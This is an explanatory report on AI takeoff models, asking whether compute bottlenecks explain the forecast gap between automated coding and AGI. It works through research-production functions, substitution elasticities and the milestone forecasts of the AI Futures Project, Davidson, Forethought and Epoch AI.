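# Do compute limits explain the multi-year gap between automated coding and AGI in AI takeoff models?

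## The gap between automated coding and AGI, and how compute could lengthen it

AI takeoff models are quantitative forecasts of how fast artificial intelligence improves once AI systems do much of the work of AI research. Nearly all of them describe a loop in which better AI speeds up research, and research produces better software, which in turn improves AI. Software here means the algorithms and data that turn computing power, or "compute", into capable models. Forecasters track progress with milestones, including AI that can do all of an AI company's coding and, later, artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do almost everything human experts can do with their minds. The time between these two milestones is roughly how much warning companies and governments would have.

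Forecasts of that time vary widely, even when the same people make them. At the short end, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, expected about four months between a "superhuman coder" and an AI that matches the best human AI researcher, and about a year between the coder and superintelligence. Eight months later, they and their colleagues replaced that forecast with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). With Lifland's parameter settings, it gave only a 43% chance of getting from full coding automation to superintelligence in under three years.

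Some of the apparent gap comes from subtracting one median date from another. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland put the median date for automated coding at about 2032 and for AGI at about 2035. Those dates are three years apart, but Lifland's median for the gap itself was about 1.25 years. The difference arises because the distributions have long tails. Lifland's median time from automated coding to superintelligence was two years, but the 80th percentile was ten or more. These slow scenarios make the median date of AGI later without changing the typical gap much. Lifland expects growth in compute and in human research staff to slow sharply in the 2030s, which lengthens the tail.

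Even after that correction, the gap could plausibly last months or years. Scarce compute is a plausible explanation for a longer gap, because a company can copy an AI coder far faster than it can obtain more chips. But ideas may also get harder to find, AI may be slow to acquire good research judgement, or the two milestones may be far apart in capability.

### The milestones

The AI Futures Project has an operational test for each of its milestones. An Automated Coder (AC) could replace all the human coders at a leading AI project. If it were deployed today in their place, using 5% of the company's compute, the project would progress as fast as it would with human coders working without AI help.

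A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI software research. It must qualify as an AC and have excellent research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. The standard is a research staff in which everyone is as good as its best member.

Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which makes it the closest of these milestones to AGI. It could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It must be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once on half of the country's AI compute, but it need not do all of them at once. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) covers the same range of work, but its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median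 professional.

"Takeoff interval" means the calendar time between two such milestones, by default AC and TED-AI. Its length depends partly on how the milestones are defined, regardless of compute. The 2025 forecast's superhuman coder was a stricter milestone than AC, because it required that a company be able to run 30 agents per human researcher, each working 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. An interval that starts at this later milestone is shorter than one that starts at AC. The milestones also differ in scope, since AC and SAR concern research inside one company, whereas TED-AI and ASI concern cognitive work in general. The AI Futures Project describes its translation from research ability to general ability as very rough, so the estimated distance to TED-AI depends partly on a guess about how far skill at AI research carries over to other jobs.

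### What is left after coding

An AI company that has automated coding still has research to do. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide that research into implementing experiments (writing the code, running it, monitoring the run) and selecting them (having ideas, ranking them, interpreting the results). They forecast that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but speed up the whole project far less, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Their best guess was that overall software progress would speed up fivefold, and they stress that this is a guess.

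Computer engineers call this arithmetic Amdahl's law. If coding filled 80% of a project's time, making it instantaneous would leave the other 20%, so the project could run at most five times faster. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, assumes, by the same rule, that when AI automates a fraction f of the tasks, human labour becomes 1/(1−f) times as productive.

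Automated coding saves some experiment compute. AI coders can catch bugs before a run starts, stop a failing run early, or find a smaller experiment that answers the same question. But the AI Futures Project expects further coding gains to matter less as compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck. After that, progress depends on getting more out of each experiment, which requires research taste.

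Nobody knows how far AI's research taste will lag behind its coding when an automated coder (AC) arrives. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). They expect a lag because code is easier to grade than research. Tests can show whether a program works, but the worth of a research direction may take a long time to become clear, so companies have less feedback for training research taste.

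### Three uses of compute

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three points at which a shortage of compute can slow the loop.

Training compute is what a company uses to train the model itself. When it is scarce, capabilities grow slowly even if researchers keep finding better algorithms. The problem is worse if many algorithmic advances help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues include an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until training compute catches up.

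Researchers use experiment compute to test ideas, so a shortage slows the discovery of better algorithms, however many researchers there are. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents the sceptic's case before arguing against it. On this view, machine learning researchers have to run experiments to learn what works. They can use compute more efficiently up to a point, but ideas get harder to find and each new one needs more experiments than the last, so progress eventually slows if the stock of chips is fixed.

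Inference compute runs the trained models, including any that work as AI researchers. If a company doesn't have enough of it, it can run fewer of these researchers or must run them more slowly, and a more capable model adds less labour than it could. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only this use of compute, not bottlenecks in training or experiments.

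A company can move chips from one use to another, so a shortage in one use depends partly on how much compute the company gives the others. Outsiders know little about how companies divide their compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments took the other 90%. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, rely on a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in the same year. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the two sources classify the same runs differently, and the 90% does include every training run whose results never reached a public product. Almost no figures are available for inference, apart from OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going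 to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

### The common equations

Many of these models share an equation for software progress that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe economic growth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software among other fields. In letters suited to AI, it reads:

growth rate of S = k × R^λ × S^(−β)

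S is software efficiency, so doubling S halves the compute the company needs for a given capability. Effective compute, the usual measure of progress in these models, is physical compute multiplied by S. R is research input, which combines the work of researchers with the experiments they run, and k is a scaling constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research effort adds up at any one time. At λ = 1, doubling research input doubles the speed of progress, while a lower value means that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, a fourfold rise in software efficiency halves the growth rate unless research input rises to compensate.

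Dividing λ by β gives r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the same equation and sets r to about 1.25, based on Erdil and colleagues' estimates for fields such as computer vision and computer chess.

When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. If research needs only labour, this also doubles R. The extra effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and the greater difficulty of new ideas multiplies it by 2^(−β), so growth speeds up whenever λ exceeds β, or equivalently whenever r exceeds 1. With λ = 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 13% less time than the one before if r = 1.25, and 19% more if r = 0.8. Self-sustaining acceleration without growth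 in physical compute is called a software intelligence explosion.

Everything in that argument hangs on labour being all that research needs. If research also needs experiments, R has to combine labour, L, with experiment compute, C. The simplest formula for doing so is the Cobb-Douglas function:

R = L^a × C^(1−a)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour counts. Multiplying labour by ten multiplies research input by 10^a. Returns to labour diminish, but research input has no ceiling, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

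A more general formula has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

R = [w × L^ρ + (1−w) × C^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here w is labour's weight and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. At σ = 1, where ρ (rho) is 0, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is above 1, labour and compute substitute easily for each other. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and research input has a ceiling, because L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, leaving only the compute term. With equal weights and both inputs measured relative to today's, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ) times the present research input.

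Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for a software intelligence explosion in each case, assuming an AI that can fully stand in for human researchers and a fixed amount of compute. If σ is above 1, the returns to research, r, must exceed 1, as already derived. Under Cobb-Douglas, a × r must exceed 1, so with a = 0.55, r would have to exceed about 1.8. The r of 1.25 in *GATE* would be enough if labour easily replaces experiments, but not under Cobb-Douglas with that value of a. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if β is negative, that is, if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

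These are conditions for indefinite acceleration. Getting from AC to TED-AI requires only a finite amount of progress, which a company might make long before it approached a ceiling.

Modellers disagree about which formula to use. Kwa's note for METR uses Cobb-Douglas. According to the note, Lifland did not use it because it implies that unlimited compute with a fixed workforce gives unlimited progress, which Lifland found implausible. Kwa replies that this is less absurd than it sounds, and that the choice of formula has little effect on the results anyway because the ratio of effective labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period that matters. But the size of the effect depends on how far the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1.

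### A hundredfold increase in research labour

The length of the gap can depend heavily on σ, as an example with illustrative numbers, not estimates, shows. Suppose a company would need six years of software progress to get from AC to TED-AI if its research input stayed at today's level. Now suppose AI multiplies research labour by 100 while experiment compute stays fixed. For simplicity, assume that λ is 1 and that the AI researchers don't improve along the way.

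| Research function | Speedup from 100 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour | Time to cover the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, a = 0.55 | 12.6 | none | about half a year |
| CES, equal weights, σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | 6.0 | 32 | 1 year |
| CES, equal weights, σ = 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) | 3.9 | about 6 | 1.5 years |
| CES, equal weights, σ = 0.5 (ρ = −1) | 1.98 | 2 | 3 years |

The ceilings match Forethought's. Kwa's reply holds up reasonably well near the top of the table, where moving from Cobb-Douglas to a σ of 0.83 lengthens the gap by about six months. It fails at the bottom. With σ at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour does not quite double the pace, and a millionfold increase would still leave a gap of three years. There is limited evidence on which value of σ best describes real AI research.

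A forecast of a three-year gap does not imply that the forecaster thinks compute is a tight constraint. The Cobb-Douglas function, with its 12.6-fold speedup and no ceiling, also gives a three-year gap if the milestones are 38 years of progress apart instead of six.

Even one of the fastest forecasts, by Kokotajlo and Lifland, assumes distances of that size. Their median estimates are 19 years of human-only research to get from a SAR to an AI vastly better than the best human researchers, and another 95 years to get from that system to ASI. They still forecast that the whole stretch would take about a year, because they expected AI to speed up software progress 25-fold at the start and 250-fold partway through. Either smaller speedups or longer distances would lengthen that forecast to years.

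Compute limits explain the gap to the extent that relaxing them, with all else held fixed, shortens it. Testing this requires changing one input at a time, because the gap's length alone does not reveal its cause. In the CES case with σ = 0.5, doubling experiment compute cuts the gap from three years to about a year and a half, while doubling labour again shortens it by less than a week. In the 38-year Cobb-Douglas case, doubling experiment compute cuts the gap from three years to 2.2, and doubling labour cuts it to 2.1.

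The test therefore measures how much compute contributes to the gap. Compute contributes something even in the 38-year case, and its measured contribution would grow if the company gained more compute, so any answer has to include the size of that gain. Ten times the experiment compute would cut that gap to 13 months and the CES gap to four months. The contributions of different causes also don't have to add up to 100%, because halving the distance between the milestones halves the gap in both cases, regardless of the role of compute.

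The effect of extra compute also depends on how a company uses it. In these formulas, chips that run more AI researchers count as labour. With σ at 0.5 and labour already up a hundredfold, a company that used its new chips that way would barely shorten the gap.

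## Earlier models: three years with growing compute, months with compute held fixed

Between 2023 and 2025, forecasters published several takeoff models. One assumes compute grows throughout and gives a median takeoff of about three years. The others hold compute fixed, and most of the steps they forecast take months. The models cover different stretches of progress and make different assumptions about how much research depends on compute, so their results don't imply that extra compute slows AI progress.

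### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, presents the model with growing compute. It estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means organisations would profit from the switch and could reorganise for it within a year. There must also be enough compute to replace everyone who now does the work.

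Davidson's central assumption is that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. His median estimate of that amount is 10^36 operations, and better algorithms lower the requirement. AI's capabilities therefore depend on one number, the effective compute in the largest training run, and takeoff lasts roughly as long as it takes effective compute to grow from the 20% level to the 100% level.

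Davidson's best guess is that the compute gap is 10,000-fold, with anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold plausible. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or roughly 100,000 times the compute. Data on human brains suggest a much smaller gap. A 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points, which Davidson extrapolated ("heroically", as he put it) to 120 points for a brain ten times larger. An AI model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute. The 10,000-fold figure is a compromise between such estimates. The evidence for it is thin, since none of them directly measures how hard it is to automate real jobs.

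Effective compute rises when algorithms improve, chips get cheaper, or companies spend more on the largest training run. Davidson expected investment to surge once people understood how valuable AI was. World spending on AI compute would then double about every three years. The amount of compute a dollar buys would also double about every three years at first, and software efficiency would double about every 2.2 years. Companies could also put a larger fraction of the world's AI chips into a single training run, up to a ceiling. Together these trends would multiply effective compute about fivefold a year, falling to about 2.5-fold once that fraction stopped rising. At those rates, the 10,000-fold increase would take about eight years.

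Most of that speed comes from physical compute. A 10,000-fold increase is a little over 13 doublings, so software alone, doubling every 2.2 years, would take about 29 years. Growth in physical compute cuts this to eight years. If anything, this comparison understates the role of compute, since researchers also need it to find better algorithms.

The eight-year figure excludes any help from AI. Davidson's full simulation adds further bottlenecks, which lengthen takeoff to 12 years, and then adds AI automation, which shortens it to five. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more tasks, including some in chip design and AI research. By Amdahl's law, output doubles when AI takes over half the tasks in a field. Abundant AI labour on the automated half can raise output further, up to eightfold in all, before the remaining human tasks limit it. In general, automating a fraction x of the tasks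 multiplies output by between 1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)^3. The cube reflects Davidson's guess about how much the unautomated tasks limit the gains from automating the rest.

In the Open Philanthropy model, more compute therefore makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does more of the research, which brings the next increase in capability sooner. A shortage of compute can also slow research, because software research needs physical compute for experiments, which neither human nor AI labour can fully replace. But compute for running the AI workers was rarely a bottleneck.

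The figure of three years comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which Davidson ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs taking less than 0.8 years and a tenth more than 12.5. The median climb in effective compute was about 2,000-fold, or roughly 14-fold growth a year. The run with Davidson's best guesses had a 10,000-fold climb and took about five years, or about 6.3-fold growth a year. The median climb was smaller because draws in which AGI is easy to build leave no room for a large gap. Combining the 10,000-fold climb with the 2.9-year median would therefore overstate annual growth, at about 24-fold.

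The median is also shorter because in many runs AI research is easier to automate than the wider economy, so AI has already sped up research by the start of the measured period. This also helps explain why some runs finish in under a year. Others finish that quickly because the distance left to cover is short and companies can still move many more of the world's chips into one training run, so they can cover most of it by spending more.

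None of these figures is a forecast of the interval from AC to TED-AI. Davidson's interval starts when AI could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work, which could be before or after a company automates its coding. It ends when AI matches human professionals, a lower standard than TED-AI's, which is set by top experts. Counting only tasks in software and hardware research gives a median of 4.3 years, but that interval also starts at 20%, when people still do most of the research. Davidson's best guess for the step from AGI to superintelligence was less than a year, mainly because AGI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

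Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected. According to the AI Futures Project, updating his model to reflect this moves its AGI date from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

*GATE*, built by the research organisation Epoch AI, reuses Davidson's design. Let T be the effective compute needed to automate every task, and let G be the size of the gap in factors of ten. Automation starts to rise when effective compute, C, reaches T/10^G. From there until C reaches T, the automated share of tasks, f, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of C:

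f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × [log₁₀ C − (log₁₀ T − G)] / G

Here f₀ is the share of tasks already automated at the start. With G = 4, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another quarter of the tasks that were left.

AI feeds back into research more weakly in *GATE* than in Davidson's model. In *GATE*, a planner pays for software research out of the world's economic output, so better software doesn't directly become more research labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that this slows takeoff. *GATE* also caps software efficiency at 10,000 times its 2025 level by default, whereas Davidson's default cap is a trillion. Under the lower cap, software alone could close a 10,000-fold gap only if companies had used up none of the possible improvement beforehand. Any larger gap would require more physical compute. Epoch AI describes the cap as highly speculative and lets users set it anywhere from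 50 times to 100 million times.

The endpoint in *GATE* is further away than TED-AI because it covers essentially every task in the economy, without distinguishing mental from manual work.

### The AI 2027 forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote their April 2025 forecast as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. They assumed no growth in compute and estimated how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help, with a fixed staff, a fixed supply of chips, and no training run using more compute than the starting system's. They then divided that time by the speedup they expected from AI, letting the speedup rise along the way.

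| Step | Time with humans only | Speedup from AI | Median calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 years (15% chance of none) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

In the middle row, a constant 25-fold speedup would shorten the step from 19 years to nine months. The step takes less than four months because the speedup rises towards 250-fold during it.

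Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the 19 years by supposing that the field would have accumulated ten years' worth of research by the time AI matched a company's median researcher. They assumed people would need another five years to bring AI up to the level of the best researcher, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The next milestone is twice as far away in skill, so total research has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to about 34, a difference of 19 years. Had they assumed ten years instead of five, the same method would have given 60 years.

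These numbers also imply a value for r, the returns to software research. Growing the total from ten years to 15 is about 0.6 doublings, and they expected it to make AI's research about five times as valuable, which is 2.3 doublings. That puts r at about 4, compared with Davidson's 2022 best guess of 2. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend the higher figure by arguing that measures of efficiency miss some of the gains, since better algorithms may reach abilities that older ones could not have reached with any amount of compute.

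With r this high, progress accelerates even without new chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that each doubling of research uplift in this model took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. This number is the doubling ratio, b, and a value below 1 means acceleration. If b stayed at 0.7 forever, all the doublings after the first would together take about 2.3 times as long as the first.

Scarce compute still slows research in this forecast, because Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for it when they estimated the speedups. They assume 30 copies of the SAR per human researcher, each working 30 times as fast. But a researcher who works 30 times as fast has only a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of work. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the compute would cut their pace to 60% of normal. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that researchers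 at leading companies depend more on compute, so they lowered this to 40%, then extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute, which reduced the 30-fold speedup to sevenfold.

They added a factor of three for having 30 times as many workers and another of 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher. They then applied a discount because copies of one AI share blind spots, which gave a result of 26. A second method, based on an earlier survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, gave 24. A third, which multiplied separate guesses about each way AI could help, gave 417, and they set it aside as too high.

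Without the adjustments for talent and blind spots, 900 times the labour produces about 21 times the progress on the same chips. A Cobb-Douglas function gives the same result with a labour weight of about 0.45. So the forecast allows for a substantial compute bottleneck, though its size is based largely on six answers and a guess.

The 80% interval for the step from SAR to superintelligent AI researcher runs from about two weeks to 56 years. Professional forecasters whom Kokotajlo and Lifland consulted gave a combined estimate of one year, about three times the model's median. When compute is fixed, a simulation in which good ideas run out early gets no extra compute to offset the slowdown, so the results tend to be either very fast or very slow. The AI Futures Project found its later model's results less polarised because that model includes growth in compute.

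### Whether software progress can sustain itself

Kokotajlo and Lifland derived r from guesses about milestones. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence of r in past research. They asked whether software progress would speed up or fizzle out if AI took over all of AI research and the stock of chips then stayed fixed.

They explain the question with a toy example, in which a single AI writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two AIs need three months for the six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months for the 18, so progress slows. Suppose instead the second doubling takes three papers and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many as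 the last. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and the infinite series would end after eight months, though real software would hit physical limits first. The tipping point, r = 1, is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort. They most trust Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, which is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.6 for the data efficiency of AI that learns by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, as well as new capabilities. Eth and Davidson thought each might raise r by up to a factor of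 two, and they put the current value of r at about 1 to 4.

But researchers' compute grew rapidly throughout the period these estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to people may have come from more and larger experiments. Each increase in the scale of hardware may also have made new discoveries easy, which wouldn't happen with a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered their range to about 0.5 to 2, which includes the tipping point. They made this cut by judgement, with no direct measurement of how much software progress would have slowed without the extra compute.

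They gave several reasons for not cutting further. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn about large systems from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Although training a new system can take months, a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, the company could finish in a third of the time and still increase the effective scale tenfold.

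Software efficiency would keep rising even if r were below 1. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but efficiency would rise about 30-fold in ten months.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulations

Davidson and Houlden turned the argument into a forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation starts when a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays constant from then on. The simulation combines labour and experiment compute in a Cobb-Douglas function, so extra labour can raise research output without limit even when compute is fixed. Davidson defends this assumption in a separate note on compute bottlenecks.

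The initial speedup in software progress ranges from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Surveys of researchers suggested speedups of 10 to 28, and the simulation's formula gives about 15. With a labour weight of 0.5, thinking 30 times as fast multiplies progress by 5.5, and having 30 times as many workers multiplies it by only a further 2.8, because workers in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest discoveries.

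For returns to research, they started from the estimate for computer vision and adjusted it step by step.

| Adjustment | Estimate after it |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the initial training | 4 |
| No growth in experiment compute | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software improves up to 2030 | 1.2 |

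The final figure already includes the labour weight, so it corresponds to a × r in Whitfill and Wu's condition for Cobb-Douglas, and progress accelerates if it exceeds 1. The two adjustments for fixed compute reduce the estimate from 4 to a median of 1.7, which is still just high enough for acceleration. The simulations draw values from 0.4 to 3.6, and progress slows from the start in about 40% of them.

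The third main input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden supposed that training the first AI able to automate research would take 10^28 operations, while a human brain uses about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. Matching human learning would therefore be a 10,000-fold improvement, give or take a factor of 100. They estimated that AI training could then become 10^4 to 10^10 times more efficient than human learning, partly because brains learn from very little data for their size and experts spend only a fraction of their lives studying the relevant field. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the total improvement is equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that pace. In the simulation, returns fall steadily to zero as software approaches the limit. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge a fair amount of guesswork in this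 estimate, which mainly affects how long fast progress could last.

Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would fit in more than ten. These are years of overall progress at recent rates. They assumed that half of recent progress came from compute, so three years of progress with fixed chips requires six years' worth of software improvement. The odds barely change if the company has to retrain its systems from scratch as they improve. In a version that builds up gradually from present-day AI, the chance of ten years in one rises to 32%, although they also gave that version more favourable returns and more distant limits.

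These results don't convert easily into a time from AC to TED-AI. The simulated AI replaces every researcher but has only the research ability of the people it replaces, so it falls between an AC and a SAR. The model also doesn't estimate how many years of progress separate this AI from TED-AI. A takeoff of under a year would be more likely than not if the gap were three years of progress, but unlikely if it were ten.

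### How strongly research depends on compute

Davidson's three years and the later forecasts of months cover different periods. Davidson's 2023 estimate includes a period in which people still do much of the research, while the fixed-compute models start when AI has already automated coding or all of AI research. Davidson expected the period after AGI to last less than a year. Growing compute shortens takeoff in the 2023 model, and it would do the same in the later ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland, as well as Forethought, say that allowing for more hardware would make fast progress more likely.

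Takeoff can be fast in these models even with a fixed stock of chips, because additional labour can keep making up for the lack of additional compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey-based speedup works like a Cobb-Douglas function with a labour weight of 0.45, and Davidson and Houlden's median labour weight is 0.5.

A different assumption about substitution greatly changes the result. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, a gap worth six years of software progress took three years to close, however much labour the company added. Under Davidson and Houlden's formula, 900 times the labour would close the same gap in about five months, even without further acceleration.

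## The AI Futures Model of December 2025: what makes its takeoff slow

The AI Futures Model measures takeoff from automated coding (AC) and includes compute growth, which the April 2025 forecast it replaced did not. It also treats coding and research taste as separate skills, so a user can change one without changing the other.

The model simulates many futures, each with its own draw of the uncertain inputs. With Lifland's settings, the AI Futures Project found that the median run takes about five years to get from AC to ASI, but 26% of runs take less than one year and 43% take less than three. When both are measured from a superhuman coder, 38% of runs are at least as fast as the 2025 forecast's median.

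The interval from AC to TED-AI is shorter, and the published dates allow a rough estimate. In January 2026 Lifland's median dates were mid-2032 for AC and January 2035 for TED-AI, about 2.5 years apart. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland had moved AC about 1.5 years later than the model's output and TED-AI about 1.5 years earlier, so the model's own medians must be about 5.5 years apart. Subtracting medians exaggerates the typical gap, which Lifland puts at 1.25 years. Even so, Lifland's adjustments for factors the model leaves out remove more than half of the distance between the model's two dates.

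### How coding and compute combine

In the model, coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much each experiment is worth:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Doubling taste is as good as doubling the number of experiments. Software efficiency rises with accumulated research effort, following Jones's equation.

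The model treats experiment throughput as a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function of coding labour and experiment compute. The median ρ is −0.155, which gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.87. This is close to Cobb-Douglas, but increasing only one input can raise throughput only up to a limit. Each input also has diminishing returns. Having 100 times as many coders has the same effect as making coders work ten times as fast, and a tenfold increase in compute counts as about a 4.5-fold increase.

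Lifland told AXRP that unlimited coding labour would speed up research about 15-fold if taste and experiment compute stayed the same. Lifland's 90% range for this ceiling is 2 to about 200. The next table applies the median settings, with a ceiling of 15, to different amounts of coding labour. All quantities are multiples of today's.

| Coding labour | Experiments with today's compute | Experiments with ten times the experiment compute |
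|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 11 |
| Unlimited | 15 | 67 |

The slow climb towards the ceiling of 15 is more of a constraint than the ceiling itself. A hundredfold increase in coding labour only doubles the number of experiments, and a further hundredfold increase adds about 70%. Once a company has 100 times today's coding labour, another tenfold increase would let it run a third more experiments, whereas ten times the compute would nearly triple the number. This is why coding matters less and less after AC.

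The model uses a fixed split of compute between training, experiments and AI coders. A real company would move chips to wherever they helped most, so the model may somewhat overstate the shortage of compute for experiments. Its developers left out such reallocation because they expected it to matter less than other simplifications.

### Three stages

The first stage ends with AC. To estimate how much effective compute an AC would take, the modellers extrapolate the trend in METR's measurements of time horizon to the horizon they think an AC would need. A time horizon is the length of coding task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect the trend to steepen, because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

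As effective compute approaches the required level, AI takes over more coding tasks, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. These tasks substitute poorly for one another, so the ones that still need people limit the gains from automating the rest. With Lifland's settings, software research at the end of 2025 was only about 1.1 times as fast as it would have been without AI. After AC, the time horizon does not directly affect the results.

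In the second stage, from AC to SAR, AI's research taste catches up with that of the best human researchers. The company's average taste barely rises at first, because AI replaces only the weakest researchers. Later, once nearly everyone relies on the AI's judgement, the average rises as fast as the AI improves.

Lifland's settings give a rough estimate of this stage's length. A top researcher gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as a median researcher, and every tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies AI's research taste by about 1.8. An AI that starts level with the median researcher therefore needs about 200 times the effective compute to match the top researcher. Davidson and Houlden assumed that effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year. At that rate, the increase would take 2.3 years without any speedup from automated coding.

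An AC's initial level of taste is uncertain. Kokotajlo checked the model at the point where AI makes coding about ten times as fast, which comes in May 2030 with his settings. In the model, AI then has the taste of the median researcher at an AI company, which seemed about right to him.

The third stage starts at SAR, when AI does all the research. The next research milestone is a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the company's best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median. The modellers measure these leads in standard deviations and assume that each standard deviation multiplies the value of an experiment by the same factor. Such an AI would get about 50 times as much from an experiment as a median researcher, or 14 times as much as the best. Nobody knows whether ideas that much better exist. The model includes an upper limit on taste, but it usually has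 little effect before ASI.

Getting from SAR to this researcher takes another 40,000-fold increase in effective compute with the same settings. Much of the length of takeoff therefore comes from how far apart the milestones are defined to be, and the distance to TED-AI is an even rougher guess.

The runs differ most in this last stage. Some go from SAR to ASI in months, while in others self-improvement stalls and the company reaches ASI only when it gets more compute.

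### The taste-only singularity

The fastest runs usually have a loop that needs no new chips. Better taste makes research more productive, which raises software efficiency, and more efficient software produces AI with better taste. If this loop is strong enough to make each doubling of uplift faster than the one before, even with compute and coding held still, the AI Futures Project calls it a taste-only singularity. (Uplift here means how much AI speeds up the company's software research.)

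*On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, an informal argument, describes the extreme case. Taste determines how much experimentation an advance requires, so researchers with enough taste could learn all they needed from experiments other people had already run. A shortage of experiment compute would then hardly matter.

Whether the loop accelerates depends on two numbers. One is β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and Lifland's median for it is about 0.315. The other is m, the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles, and its median is about 0.248.

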